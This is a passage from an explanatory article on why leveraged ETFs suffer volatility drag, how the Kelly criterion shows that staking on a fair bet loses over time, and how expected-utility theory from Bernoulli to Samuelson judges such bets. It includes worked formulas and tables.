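| 0.5 | −0.5% | +0.5% |
| 1 | −2% | 0 |
| 2 | −8% | −4% |
| 3 | −18% | −12% |

Inverse funds do worse in the right-hand column because the index's average simple return is then positive, and they are betting against it.

If daily returns are independent, resetting the leverage less often wouldn't remove the drag, just as spreading the same variance over more coin tosses barely changed the loss. Never resetting it avoids the drag, but then the leverage changes. Murray and Sammon consider someone who invested $10,000 of their own money and $10,000 of borrowed money in the S&P 500 in 1970 and never adjusted the position. If we ignore interest, this person would have had about $8.23 million by October 2026, and their leverage would have fallen to 1.0012.

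### Why a trend can produce a gain

A leveraged fund can also do better than its multiple of the index's return. If the index rises by 10% on two days in a row, it gains 21%. Twice that is 42%, but a 2x fund gains 44%, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If the index falls by 10% twice, it loses 19%, and the fund loses 36% instead of 38%.

To find the reason, Murray and Sammon compare a fund that resets after the first of two periods with one that waits until the end. If the index returns r₁ and then r₂, the difference in final wealth per dollar is

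L(L − 1) × r₁ × r₂

Two 10% rises give 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02, which is the extra two percentage points. A 10% rise followed by a 9.09% fall gives 2 × 0.1 × (−0.0909) ≈ −1.82%, which is the loss in the earlier table. Buying after a rise makes money if the rise continues and loses money if it reverses.

The drag is still there when the index trends. Without it, a 2x fund's wealth would be multiplied by the square of the index's growth factor, which is 1 + 2R + R², where R is now the index's return over the whole period. Murray and Sammon call R² the convexity bonus. For the index that gains 21%, the bonus adds 4.41 percentage points and the drag subtracts 2.41, which leaves the two extra points. With an annual volatility of 20%, a 2x fund without costs beats twice the index's return for the year if the index rises by more than about 25% or falls by more than about 17%. It does worse than twice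 the index's return if the index ends the year between those levels.

In *Compounding Effects in Leveraged ETFs*, Hsieh, Chang and Chen (2025) argue that volatility drag only partly explains how leveraged funds perform. They define the compounding effect as the fund's cumulative return minus L times the index's, where L is the fund's leverage ratio. If daily returns are independent, the expected effect before costs is zero when the average simple return is zero and positive otherwise. In their model of dependent returns, the expected effect is positive if returns tend to continue in the same direction and negative if they tend to reverse.

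Murray and Sammon reply that the drag can occur without reversals, and that dependence between returns also affects an ordinary stock's expected value. The two sides mostly describe different averages. If daily simple returns are independent and average zero, the fund's expected wealth stays constant, as in any fair game, so Hsieh and colleagues find no expected shortfall. But the fund's growth rate is still negative, and its wealth almost surely tends to zero.

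Those averages can be very far apart. In one of Murray and Sammon's calculations, a stock has an average daily log return of +0.04% and a daily volatility of 5%. Over 20 years, the stock's median value rises about 7.5-fold. A $10,000 investment in a 2x fund on that stock, with no costs, has a mean final value of $167 billion and a median of $1.90. The investment ends above the mean in about 0.02% of histories, where it is worth $867 trillion on average, more than common estimates of all the wealth on Earth.

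### What the funds have earned

*Path-dependence of Leveraged ETF returns* (Avellaneda and Zhang, 2009) derives an exact formula linking a leveraged fund's return to the index's return and realised variance, and tests it over quarterly periods on 56 funds. It reports that in 2008 most leveraged funds did worse than the corresponding positions without daily resets. The American regulators SEC and FINRA warned in a joint alert, *Leveraged and Inverse ETFs*, that a fund's results over more than one day can differ significantly from its daily objective.

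Hsieh and colleagues measured the compounding effect in real funds over six market periods. From February 2014 to September 2015, when the market moved sideways, all four of the S&P 500 funds they studied returned less than their multiple of the index's return. The shortfall was 4.3 percentage points for the 2x fund, 11.4 for the 3x fund, 1.8 for the −1x fund and 2.1 for the −2x fund. In the recovery from April 2020 to December 2021, the 2x fund beat its multiple by 67 percentage points and the 3x fund by 243.

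A large move in one direction isn't always enough for a fund to beat its multiple of the index's return. In February and March 2020 the S&P 500 fell by 34%, but it swung so violently on the way down that all four funds fell short of their multiples, the −2x fund by 15.6 percentage points. This comparison also makes inverse funds look better than they are in a rising market. If an index doubles, −2 times its return is −200%, but a fund can't lose more than 100%, so a −2x fund beats its multiple even if it loses everything.

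Murray and Sammon calculated what investors gained or lost in dollars between 2006 and September 2025. Funds with positive multiples earned them $114.8 billion, almost all of it from funds on broad share indices. For index funds that they could match with an unleveraged equivalent, the gain was $107.6 billion, against $61.1 billion if investors had put the same money into the unleveraged version at the same times. So drag and costs don't always outweigh the benefit of leverage. But share prices rose strongly over the period, and the advantage depended on how volatile the underlying asset was:

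| Daily volatility of the underlying asset | Gain in leveraged funds | Gain without leverage |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.5% | $78.9 billion | $39.9 billion |
| 1.5% to 2% | $30.1 billion | $17.6 billion |
| 2% to 3% | −$3.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
| above 3% | $6.4 billion | $8.3 billion |

Investors in inverse funds lost $80.3 billion. Most of that loss is probably weak evidence about drag, because betting against a rising market loses money anyway, and some investors hold inverse funds to offset risks elsewhere.

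Since 2022, American fund companies have also sold leveraged funds on single stocks, often volatile ones that have recently risen. In 2025 the assets behind these funds had an average daily volatility of 3.71%, compared with 1.35% for index funds. Because the drag depends on the square of volatility, Murray and Sammon put it at 29.3% a year for a 2x single-stock fund and 4.5% for a 2x index fund. With typical costs, a stock with a daily volatility of 5% has to rise 98% in a year for a 2x fund to match it. At a daily volatility of 1%, it has to rise 8.4%, mostly because of fees and interest. Drag alone would require a rise of about 2.6%.

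A strong enough trend can still clear such hurdles. In 2024, shares of the chip maker NVIDIA returned 171%, and a 2x fund on them returned more than twice as much, 382% after costs.

Two older mutual funds give a longer record. ULPIX aims for twice the daily return of the S&P 500, and UOPIX for twice that of the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies. Murray and Sammon added back the funds' fees and estimated interest costs for March 1999 to September 2024. Even then, ULPIX's growth factor was 72.7% below the square of its index's growth factor, and UOPIX's was 89.9% below, which is about 5% and 8.6% a year. Some of this shortfall came from trading costs and extra financing charges rather than drag.

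The approximation also leaves out sudden ruin. Peters and Adamou calculate that an investor who kept a multiple of 4.89 or more on the S&P 500 would have lost everything on 19 October 1987, when the index fell by 20.47%. On 14 July 2026 shares in the car maker Lucid fell by more than half during the day on bankruptcy rumours, then recovered to close down 16.15%. The bank behind a 2x fund on the stock had already closed out its swap, and the fund's shareholders got nothing.

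XIV, a note that gained when an index of expected stock-market volatility fell, had an average daily return of 0.234% from November 2011 to 15 February 2018. Earning exactly that every day would have turned $1 into $40.25, but the actual returns turned it into $0.94. Much of the gap comes from two weeks in February 2018, when the note's value fell from $108.37 to $5.99.

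## What does the Kelly criterion say about a bet with no edge?

The Kelly criterion is the rule of staking the fraction of wealth that gives the highest growth rate. For a fair bet taken by itself, that fraction is zero, so anyone who stakes 20% on a fair coin is betting too much. Someone who stakes 50% on a coin toss they win 60% of the time is also betting too much. Both lose almost everything in the long run, even though the second bettor has an edge.

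### A gambler with a private wire

Claude Shannon had defined the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information, but his theorem gave the rate a practical meaning only for people who encode their messages suitably. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956), a researcher at Bell Labs, looked for a situation in which the rate matters without any coding.

He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams before anyone else knows them. The gambler can still bet at even odds. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler stakes everything and doubles the money each time. If it is right only with probability p, staking everything still maximises expected wealth, but the gambler will almost surely go broke. Kelly therefore let the gambler stake a fraction f each time and looked for the f with the highest growth rate,

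g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

The slope of this function is

p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f) = (2p − 1 − f) / ((1 + f)(1 − f))

The slope is positive as long as f is below 2p − 1 and negative above it, so growth is highest at

f = 2p − 1

Under the Kelly criterion, a gambler betting at even odds should stake a fraction of wealth equal to the edge, which is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. A gambler whose tips are right 60% of the time should stake 20%.

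Measured in base-2 logarithms, the highest growth rate equals Shannon's transmission rate for the wire. A wire that is right 60% of the time transmits about 0.029 bits per game, so the gambler's median wealth doubles about every 34 games. If the wire is right only half the time, the transmission rate, the best stake and the highest growth rate are all zero. Kelly remarks that this gives further meaning to "fair odds".

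Kelly chose the logarithm because the logarithms of successive returns add together over repeated bets. He made no assumption about how much the gambler values money, but his argument does require the gambler to reinvest his winnings. Kelly gives the example of a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. This man should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return.

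A fair bet can also be worth taking as a hedge. Suppose horses A and B both pay 2 to 1. A wins half the time and B a third of the time, so a bet on B is fair. A third horse wins one race in six, but its odds are too poor to be worth backing. Someone who bets only on A should stake 25% of their wealth, for a growth rate of 0.059. Kelly's formulas for several horses give a stake of a third of wealth on A and a sixth on B, which turns 100 into 150 if A wins, 100 if B wins and 50 otherwise. This raises the growth rate to 0.087. Kelly points out that a gambler may even back a horse with a negative expected gain for this reason.

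### What Breiman proved

Kelly showed only that his gambler eventually overtakes anyone who stakes a different constant fraction, and then stays ahead. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Breiman extended the comparison to strategies that vary the fraction, including in response to earlier results. He assumed independent rounds of the same game, with a finite number of possible outcomes.

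Suppose a Kelly bettor and a rival start with the same amount. Breiman proved that the rival's wealth divided by the Kelly bettor's almost surely approaches a finite limit with an expected value of at most 1, so the rival's relative lead cannot grow without bound. If the rival never risks everything, the Kelly bettor's relative lead grows without bound in exactly those histories where the rival's shortfalls in expected log return add up to infinity.

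Neither result requires an edge. On a fair coin, the Kelly bettor stakes nothing and keeps the starting 100. A rival who stakes a fraction fₙ of wealth in round n falls short by about fₙ²/2 in expected log growth that round. The rival's wealth therefore tends to zero exactly when the sum of the squared fractions is infinite, as Wang and colleagues also found.

Breiman also proved that, in games with an edge, the Kelly bettor's expected time to reach a distant target is at least as short as anyone else's. This assumes that the possible changes in log wealth aren't all multiples of one number. For nearer targets, a rival may be faster on average, but only by a limited number of rounds, and the same limit applies to every target.

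With a fixed number of tosses, another strategy can give a better chance than Kelly betting of reaching a given target. But on a favourable coin, the Kelly bettor's chance approaches the best possible chance as the number of tosses grows.

### Betting too much on a good coin

Everyone starts with 100 and bets on heads at even odds, with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The growth rate changes with the stake.

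| Stake fraction | Growth rate | Median wealth after 100 rounds | Mean wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | +0.0150 | 450 | 724 |
| 20% | +0.0201 | 749 | 5,050 |
| 30% | +0.0147 | 437 | 33,930 |
| 38.9% | about 0 | about 100 | about 179,000 |
| 50% | −0.0340 | 3.3 | 1.4 million |
| 100% | minus infinity | 0 | 8.3 billion |

The growth rate peaks at a stake of 20%, returns to zero near 38.9% and is negative beyond that. Stakes of 10% and 30% give nearly the same growth, but the 30% bettor's log wealth swings about three times as much from round to round.

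Expected wealth rises with the stake, because each extra unit staked has an expected gain of 0.2. A bettor who stakes 50% of their wealth each round has an expected gain of 10% a round, but typically loses 97% of their wealth over 100 rounds. Over more and more rounds, expected wealth grows without limit, while actual wealth almost surely tends to zero.

*The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) also states that at exactly the zero-growth stake, wealth almost surely swings ever more widely, rising above every level and falling arbitrarily close to zero. Breiman credits Dubins and Savage with discovering this critical stake.

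### As the edge disappears

A weaker bias lowers both the Kelly stake and the zero-growth stake. The last column gives the growth rate for someone who keeps staking 20%.

| Chance of heads | Kelly stake | Zero-growth stake | Growth at the Kelly stake | Growth at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 38.9% | 0.0201 | +0.0201 |
| 55% | 10% | 19.9% | 0.0050 | −0.0001 |
| 53% | 6% | 12.0% | 0.0018 | −0.0082 |
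| 51% | 2% | 4.0% | 0.0002 | −0.0164 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.0204 |

The 53% coin is Thorp's example. Even at the best stake, wealth takes about 385 rounds to double.

When a bet has no edge, the Kelly stake is zero and every positive stake is overbetting. The growth curve starts at zero, and its slope there equals the edge. A positive edge makes the curve rise at first, so a small enough stake makes money over time. With a fair coin, the curve starts level and then bends down, so the zero-growth stake is also zero.

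For other bets we can use the same series as for volatility drag. Let μ be the edge and σ² the variance of the gain per unit staked. When the edge and the stake are small,

growth rate ≈ fμ − f²σ²/2

If a bettor stakes a fraction f of wealth on each bet, and the bet has mean return μ and variance σ², wealth grows at a rate of about μf − σ²f²/2 per bet. The first term is the expected return and the second is the drag from volatility. Growth is highest at f = μ/σ², the Kelly stake, and falls to zero at twice that stake. If μ is zero, only the drag remains, so the Kelly stake is zero and any larger stake loses money over time.

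For the 60% coin, this gives a Kelly stake of 20.8% and a zero-growth stake of 41.7%, both slightly too high. Tepelyan and Lam (2026), in *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws*, give the exact Kelly stake for any bet that either wins a fixed amount or loses the whole stake:

f = μ / (μ + σ²/(1 + μ))

As the edge shrinks, this approaches μ/σ². In continuous time the parabola is exact.

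### The belief behind a stake

Staking 20% of one's wealth on heads at even odds has the same effect as putting 60% on heads and 40% on tails. Either way, a gambler who starts with 100 ends up with 120 if the coin lands heads and 80 if it lands tails. Kelly found that when the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler should divide the whole bankroll among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. A Kelly bettor would therefore stake 20% on heads if they thought the coin landed heads 60% of the time.

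If the coin is in fact fair, the belief is wrong, and we can measure by how much. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a belief Q from the truth P is

D(P‖Q) = sum over all outcomes of P × ln(P/Q)

It is zero if the belief is exactly right and positive otherwise. For a fair coin and a belief in a 60% coin,

D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

This is exactly the amount by which the bettor's log wealth falls per round on average. More generally, as *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) explains, a gambler's growth rate is the bookmaker's divergence from the truth minus the gambler's own:

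growth rate = D(truth‖odds) − D(truth‖belief)

At fair odds the first term is zero, so no belief can produce growth. The best the gambler can do is agree with the odds. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) notes that someone who spreads their money in line with the odds keeps the same wealth whatever happens.

The formula also explains why someone can lose money on a coin that favours them. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the odds are even, and the bettor believes the chance is 80%. The odds are off by 0.020 and the belief by 0.105, so the bettor's growth rate is −0.085. Wealth grows only if the bettor's belief is closer to the truth than the odds are. A stake of 38.9% corresponds to a belief of about 69.5%, which by this measure is as far from the truth as the even odds are.

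The divergence isn't symmetric. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) shows that when a Kelly bettor bets on a horse they think underpriced, the growth they expect is the reverse divergence, that of the market's odds from their belief. Someone who stakes 20% on a fair coin at even odds, believing it has a 60% chance of winning, therefore expects to gain 0.0201 a round but loses 0.0204 on average.

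### Edges that are smaller than they look

In practice, people stake 20% on a fair coin only because they mistakenly think they have an edge, and this mistake is easy to make. If we toss 50 fair coins 100 times each, there is about a 76% chance that at least one lands heads 60 times or more. Someone who picks that coin and stakes 20% of their wealth on each later toss still has no edge, and will lose money at the same rate as with any other fair coin.

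Thorp, who developed card counting in blackjack and used Kelly's rule at the tables, gives several reasons why estimates of an edge tend to be too high. Much of the success of a system found by searching old data may be due to chance. A system that does work attracts other people's money, which reduces the edge. Rules, taxes and commissions change, and even a good card counter gets tired and makes mistakes.

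The growth lost depends on how wrong the estimate is. Meister (2024), in *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets*, finds that near the Kelly stake, this loss is proportional to the square of the error in the stake. On the 60% coin, staking one percentage point too much reduces growth by about 0.00005 a round, and staking ten points too much reduces it by about a hundred times that. So small errors hardly matter, but overestimating the edge by a factor of two eliminates all the growth.

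The next table uses the parabola to compare three bettors who stake half, all or one and a half times the Kelly fraction implied by their estimated edge. A growth rate of 1 is what the full Kelly bettor expected. Thorp discusses the cases in the first three rows, and the last row follows from the same formula.

| True edge | Half Kelly | Full Kelly | 1.5 times Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the estimate | 1.25 | 2 | 2.25 |
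| as estimated | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| half the estimate | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| none | −0.25 | −1 | −2.25 |

If there is no edge, a full Kelly bettor loses money about as fast as they had hoped to gain it. A half Kelly bettor loses a quarter as fast, but gives up a quarter of the growth if the edge is as estimated.

Investors face the same problem. Thorp estimates that shares in the S&P 500 return 11% a year with a volatility of 15%. Under the Kelly criterion, investors who can borrow at 6% should hold shares worth 222% of their wealth. At a borrowing rate of 8%, this falls to 133%. The expected return on shares is much harder to know than an interest rate, and an error of two percentage points in it changes the stake by the same amount.

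*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a forecaster can be more accurate than the market and still lose money by Kelly betting. In the paper's example, an event has three possible outcomes with true probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%. The market's prices imply 80%, 10% and 10%, and the forecaster estimates 64%, 32% and 4%. By the usual quadratic score, which adds up the squared errors, the forecaster is slightly more accurate than the market. But a Kelly bettor with the forecaster's beliefs loses 28% of their money on average in one round.

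Gu and colleagues attribute the negative growth rate to the Kelly criterion's assumption that the forecast is true. The choice of score also matters. The forecaster gives the most likely outcome only a 4% chance, a mistake that the Kullback–Leibler divergence penalizes much more heavily than the quadratic score does. The forecaster is worse than the market when measured by divergence, so the formula predicts a negative growth rate. Gu and colleagues construct a different strategy for each score. Each strategy has an expected profit whenever the forecaster beats the market on that score and trading barely moves the price.

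### Why bettors stake less than the Kelly fraction

Fractional Kelly betting means staking a fixed share of the Kelly fraction, such as half. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) lists the two main criticisms of the full stake as large short-term risk and sensitivity to estimation errors. A smaller stake helps with both.

Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, prove that the variance of the log return always rises with the stake, even where growth no longer does. In their example of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the Kelly stake is 50% of wealth. Cutting it to 25% lowers the growth rate by about 27% but the variance by 78%, which makes a profit within a lifetime more likely. By Thorp's formula, a full Kelly investor with a growth rate of 10% a year needs 80 years to be about 98% sure of being ahead. An investor who stakes half as much needs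 about 36 years.

How much smaller the stake should be depends on the quality of the estimates. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) considers a pool of possible bets whose true edges vary around zero with variance s². If the bettor's estimates have errors with variance τ², the best share of the Kelly fraction is

s² / (s² + τ²)

If the errors in a bettor's estimates are as large as the real differences between edges, the bettor should stake half the Kelly fraction. Staking the full fraction would give an expected growth rate of zero. If true edges are typically around 2% and errors around 4%, the best stake is a fifth of the Kelly fraction. A Bayesian statistician would shrink the estimated edge toward zero by the same factor, so fractional Kelly on the raw estimate is the same as full Kelly on the shrunken estimate.

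Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming anything about errors. Someone who stakes a share λ of the Kelly fraction bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is

λ × own belief + (1 − λ) × market's probability

At even odds, a half Kelly bettor who believes a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads acts as if the chance were 55% and stakes 10% of their wealth. When λ is zero, the bettor accepts the market's probability, sees no edge and bets nothing.

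Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, used both methods. According to *KellyBench* (2026), he blended his model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, then staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount because the estimates might still be wrong. He also had to limit his bets because large ones moved the odds against him.

### When everyone in the market is a Kelly bettor

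So far we have taken the odds as given, but if Kelly bettors trade only with each other, their beliefs and wealth determine the odds. Suppose Carol thinks a coin is fair and Dan thinks it lands heads 60% of the time. Each has $100, and they trade a contract that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that supply equals demand when the price is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by wealth, which here is $0.55.

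At that price, Dan stakes 11.11 on heads and Carol stakes 9.09 on tails. If the coin lands heads, Dan has 109.09 and Carol has 90.91. If it lands tails, Dan has 88.89 and Carol has 111.11. In either case, each person's wealth is multiplied by the probability they gave the result and divided by the market's probability for it.

This is the same calculation as Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose an onlooker at first thinks Carol and Dan are equally likely to be right. After one head, the onlooker should give Dan's theory a probability of 0.5 × 0.6/0.55, or 54.5%, which is exactly Dan's share of the money.

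Each head multiplies the ratio of Dan's wealth to Carol's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The ratio therefore follows the same path as the bettor's wealth in the running example. If the coin is fair, the median ratio after 100 tosses is 0.13, which leaves Dan with about 23 and Carol with 177. As Dan loses money, the price moves toward 0.5, and Carol has less reason to trade. If they had both thought the coin was fair from the start, neither would have bet anything.

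Dan would win in the long run if the true chance of heads were at least a little over 55%. In general, the money goes to the bettor whose belief has the smallest divergence from the truth, even if nobody's belief is correct.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth and randomly chosen, fixed beliefs. After 15 rounds, in which the event happened 10 times, the richest bettors were those who believed the probability was about two thirds. The distribution of wealth matched what a Bayesian who started with no opinion would believe about the probability. The market price followed the observed frequency closely because money kept moving to the bettors with better forecasts.

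They also prove a guarantee that holds for any sequence of events. If we penalise each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the market's total penalty exceeds any trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. If 100 traders start with equal wealth, the market's total penalty exceeds the best trader's by at most about 4.6, however long they trade.

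When all the bettors staked a fifth of the Kelly fraction, wealth stayed more evenly spread, and the price remained more volatile, behaving like an average that gives recent events more weight. So smaller stakes, which protect individual bettors, can make the market slower to settle on the right probability.

*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) uses such a market to compare forecasts that change during a game. Each model starts with the same amount of money and bets against the others whenever a forecast changes. In one example, Bob and Alice make the same set of forecasts over four quarters of a basketball game, but Bob is slower to reach the right ones. Their average scores on standard measures are identical, yet Bob loses $9.45 of his $50 to Alice.

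Beuoy also simulated games with a known correct model and one incorrect rival, using 110 combinations of the two. After one game, the Kelly method identified the correct model more often than the standard scores did in 50 combinations, and less often in 46. When winnings carried over from game to game, it did better in 98 combinations after five games.

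## Is it a loss for someone without logarithmic utility?

Staking a constant fraction of wealth on fair bets is a loss for anyone averse to risk, whether or not their utility is logarithmic. More risk-averse people lose more. In the running example, each round costs someone with logarithmic utility the equivalent of 2% of their wealth, compared with 1% for a bolder person and 4% for a more cautious one. It costs nothing to someone who values every extra unit of money equally.

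These figures come from expected-utility theory, in which each level of wealth has a utility, a number for how much the person values it, and people choose the option with the highest average utility. Economists, mathematicians and physicists have long argued over whether the growth rate gives people a reason to act that doesn't depend on their utility. Most of that argument concerns bets that favor the bettor.

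### Bernoulli's price for a fair game

*Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), the English translation of Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 Latin paper, describes a very poor man with a lottery ticket that pays either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal probability. Bernoulli thinks the man could sensibly sell it for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be unwise not to buy it at that price. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats for both men, so expected value can't be the right guide for both of them.

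Bernoulli assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. A ducat then means twice as much to someone with half the fortune. Adding up these small gains gives the logarithm. He allowed for exceptions, such as a prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. (That prisoner might sensibly stake everything on one fair toss.)

Under logarithmic utility, a gamble is worth the geometric mean of the fortunes it can lead to. In Bernoulli's example, two players each have 100 ducats and stake 50 on a fair game. Each will end with 50 or 150 ducats, a prospect worth √(50 × 150), or just under 87 ducats. Each player therefore loses the equivalent of more than 13 ducats by agreeing to play. A player who stakes the same 50 out of a fortune of 200 loses the equivalent of only a little over six.

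Bernoulli calls this "Nature's admonition to avoid the dice altogether", and says that anyone who bets any part of a fortune on a fair game acts irrationally. By his rule, staking 20 out of 100 on a fair coin is worth √(120 × 80), or 97.98, a loss of about 2%. Median wealth also falls by about 2% per toss when someone keeps staking a fifth of their current wealth, but Bernoulli's calculation is for a single toss.

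He also worked out how much better than fair the terms must be. Someone with wealth W who stands to win an amount a on an even chance should stake at most

W × a / (W + a)

With 100 in hand and 20 to win, the limit is 16.67, because a rise to 120 and a fall to 83.33 cancel out.

Bernoulli applied this reasoning to insurance, as Whitworth later did. Caius, a merchant in St Petersburg, has goods worth 10,000 rubles coming by sea from Amsterdam at a time of year when five ships in a hundred sink. A fair premium would be 500 rubles, but nobody will insure the cargo for less than 800. Bernoulli calculates that Caius should pay if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and that an insurer should have at least 14,243 rubles before taking on the risk.

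### The sure sum that a bet is worth

Shortly before Bernoulli, Gabriel Cramer proposed measuring the value of wealth by its square root. Bernoulli found this theory remarkably similar to his own, which used the logarithm, and the two lead to the same decision on fair bets. Both functions are concave, so by Jensen's inequality every fair bet lowers average utility. This is nearly the definition of risk aversion, since a risk-averse person prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average.

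Cramer and Bernoulli differ on how bad the bet is. We can compare their answers using the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a person values as much as the gamble. For square-root utility, the average of √120 (10.954) and √80 (8.944) is 9.949, and squaring that gives a certainty equivalent of 98.99. The bet costs this person 1.01, half as much as it costs someone with logarithmic utility.

Both functions belong to a family in which relative risk aversion, γ, is the same at every level of wealth:

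u(w) = w^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ln w when γ = 1

For these utility functions, the certainty equivalent of a round is the same percentage of wealth no matter how rich the bettor is. Over independent rounds, these percentages multiply. In the table, each person starts with 100 and bets 20% of their current wealth on a fair coin each round.

| Utility | γ | Certainty equivalent of one round | Of 100 rounds |
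|---|---|---|---|
| w² | −1 | 101.98 | 711 |
| w (linear) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| √w | ½ | 98.99 | 36 |
| ln w | 1 | 97.98 | 13 |
| −1/w | 2 | 96.00 | 1.7 |
| −1/w⁴ | 5 | 90.94 | 0.008 |

The person in the top row likes risk and gains from the bet. Everyone in the rows below the linear one loses, and someone with a γ of 5 would give up almost all of the 100 to avoid playing a hundred rounds.

To see where these numbers come from, expand the utility of wealth after one round:

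u(W + W·f·X) ≈ u(W) + u′(W)·W·f·X + ½u″(W)·W²·f²·X²

The middle term averages zero because the bet is fair. The last term averages ½u″(W)·W²·f²σ², which is negative if the curve bends downward. Dividing by u′(W), the value of one extra unit of money, turns this loss of utility into a sum of money. As a share of wealth, the loss is

γf²σ²/2, where γ = −W·u″(W)/u′(W)

For a 20% stake, this gives 1% for the square root, 2% for the logarithm and 4% for −1/w, all close to the exact figures. For γ = 5, it gives 10%, somewhat more than the exact 9.1%.

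Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, derives the corresponding result for an investor in continuous time. If cash earns nothing and an asset has expected return μ and volatility s, the wealth of an investor with a fraction f in the asset has the growth rate familiar from the Kelly criterion, μf − f²s²/2. The certainty equivalent grows at the rate

μf − γf²s²/2

With no edge, μ is zero and only the second term of each formula remains. These terms are equal only when γ is 1, so the growth rate measures what a fair bet costs a person with logarithmic utility. It overstates the cost for someone less cautious and understates it for someone more cautious.

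### More rounds don't make a fair bet acceptable

Samuelson argued in 1963 that someone who would refuse a bet at every level of wealth should also refuse any series of such bets. His paper, *Risk and Uncertainty*, addresses people who turn down a single favourable bet but would accept a hundred of them because they trust the law of large numbers to make the series safe. Samuelson observes that if losing $100 hurts a lot, losing $10,000 must also hurt, and a hundred bets make that loss possible.

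Whatever wealth the person has before the hundredth bet, they would rather skip that bet, so they prefer ninety-nine bets to a hundred. By the same reasoning, they prefer ninety-eight to ninety-nine, and so on down to none.

Fair bets meet Samuelson's condition for every risk-averse person. A series of them is therefore worse for that person than not playing, whether the stake is a constant fraction of wealth, a fixed sum or an amount that depends on earlier results. The proof doesn't use the growth rate or the long run.

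How much a risk-averse person loses in the long run depends on how they value great wealth. For everyone in the table with a positive γ, the certainty equivalent shrinks toward zero. But suppose someone's utility is w + √w, so an extra unit of money always adds more than 1 to their utility, however rich they are. The average of w stays at 100 and the average of √w tends to zero, so their expected utility tends to 100. Their certainty equivalent therefore falls toward about 90.5, and they never lose more than the equivalent of 9.5, no matter how long they play.

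Linear utility is the limiting case, in which the bettor loses nothing over any fixed number of rounds. The loss would be the whole 100 only if play never ended and the bettor valued the limiting wealth itself.

### Is growth a reason in itself?

Utility functions are hard to observe, but anyone can compute a geometric mean from a list of returns. Latane (1957), a thesis on choosing investments, gives methods for finding the portfolio with the highest geometric mean return. After sections on Bernoulli's utility function and individual risk preference, it has one headed "The Need for an Objective Criterion". Breiman's theorems about the Kelly bettor's long-run lead later provided a strong argument for such a criterion.

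Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, denies that maximising the geometric mean at every stage comes close to maximising the expected utility of final wealth, however long the sequence. People had believed that it would because wealth is a product of many factors. Samuelson returned to the subject in a 1979 article written almost entirely in words of one syllable, *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011). He grants there that the growth maximiser will, with odds that tend to one, "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but he doesn't regard this as a reason to change his tastes.

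In letters to William Ziemba, a finance scholar who uses and defends the Kelly criterion, Samuelson illustrated the point with three investors. Ziemba (2016) reports the example in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*. Tom has square-root utility, Dick has logarithmic utility and Harriet has the utility −1/w. In each period a stock either quadruples or falls to a quarter of its price, with equal probability, and cash earns nothing. Tom does best by putting all his wealth in the stock, Dick by putting in half and Harriet by putting in two ninths.

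Suppose Dick persuades Harriet to keep half her wealth invested, as he does. Her median wealth then grows by 25% a period, compared with about 18% under her own plan. After 100 periods, Dick's plan is ahead of hers with a probability of 96%. But Harriet wants the average of 1/w to be as low as possible. Under Dick's plan, a good period multiplies 1/w by 0.4 and a bad one multiplies it by 1.6. These average 1, so to Harriet the plan is worth the same as leaving her money in cash. Her own plan raises her certainty equivalent by 11% a period, so her loss from following Dick's plan grows with the horizon. If both plans start with 100, hers is worth as much to her as a certain 287 after ten periods and a certain 3.8 million after 100, while Dick's is still worth 100.

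Ziemba accepts Samuelson's mathematics and agrees that maximising expected log wealth is best only for someone with logarithmic utility, and that a Kelly bettor can lose heavily over any finite period. In one of his simulations, bettors started with 1,000 and made 700 bets with an average profit of 14% of the stake. Over 1,000 trials, full Kelly bettors finished with a median of 17,269 and a minimum of 18, while half Kelly bettors finished with a median of 8,043 and a minimum of 145.

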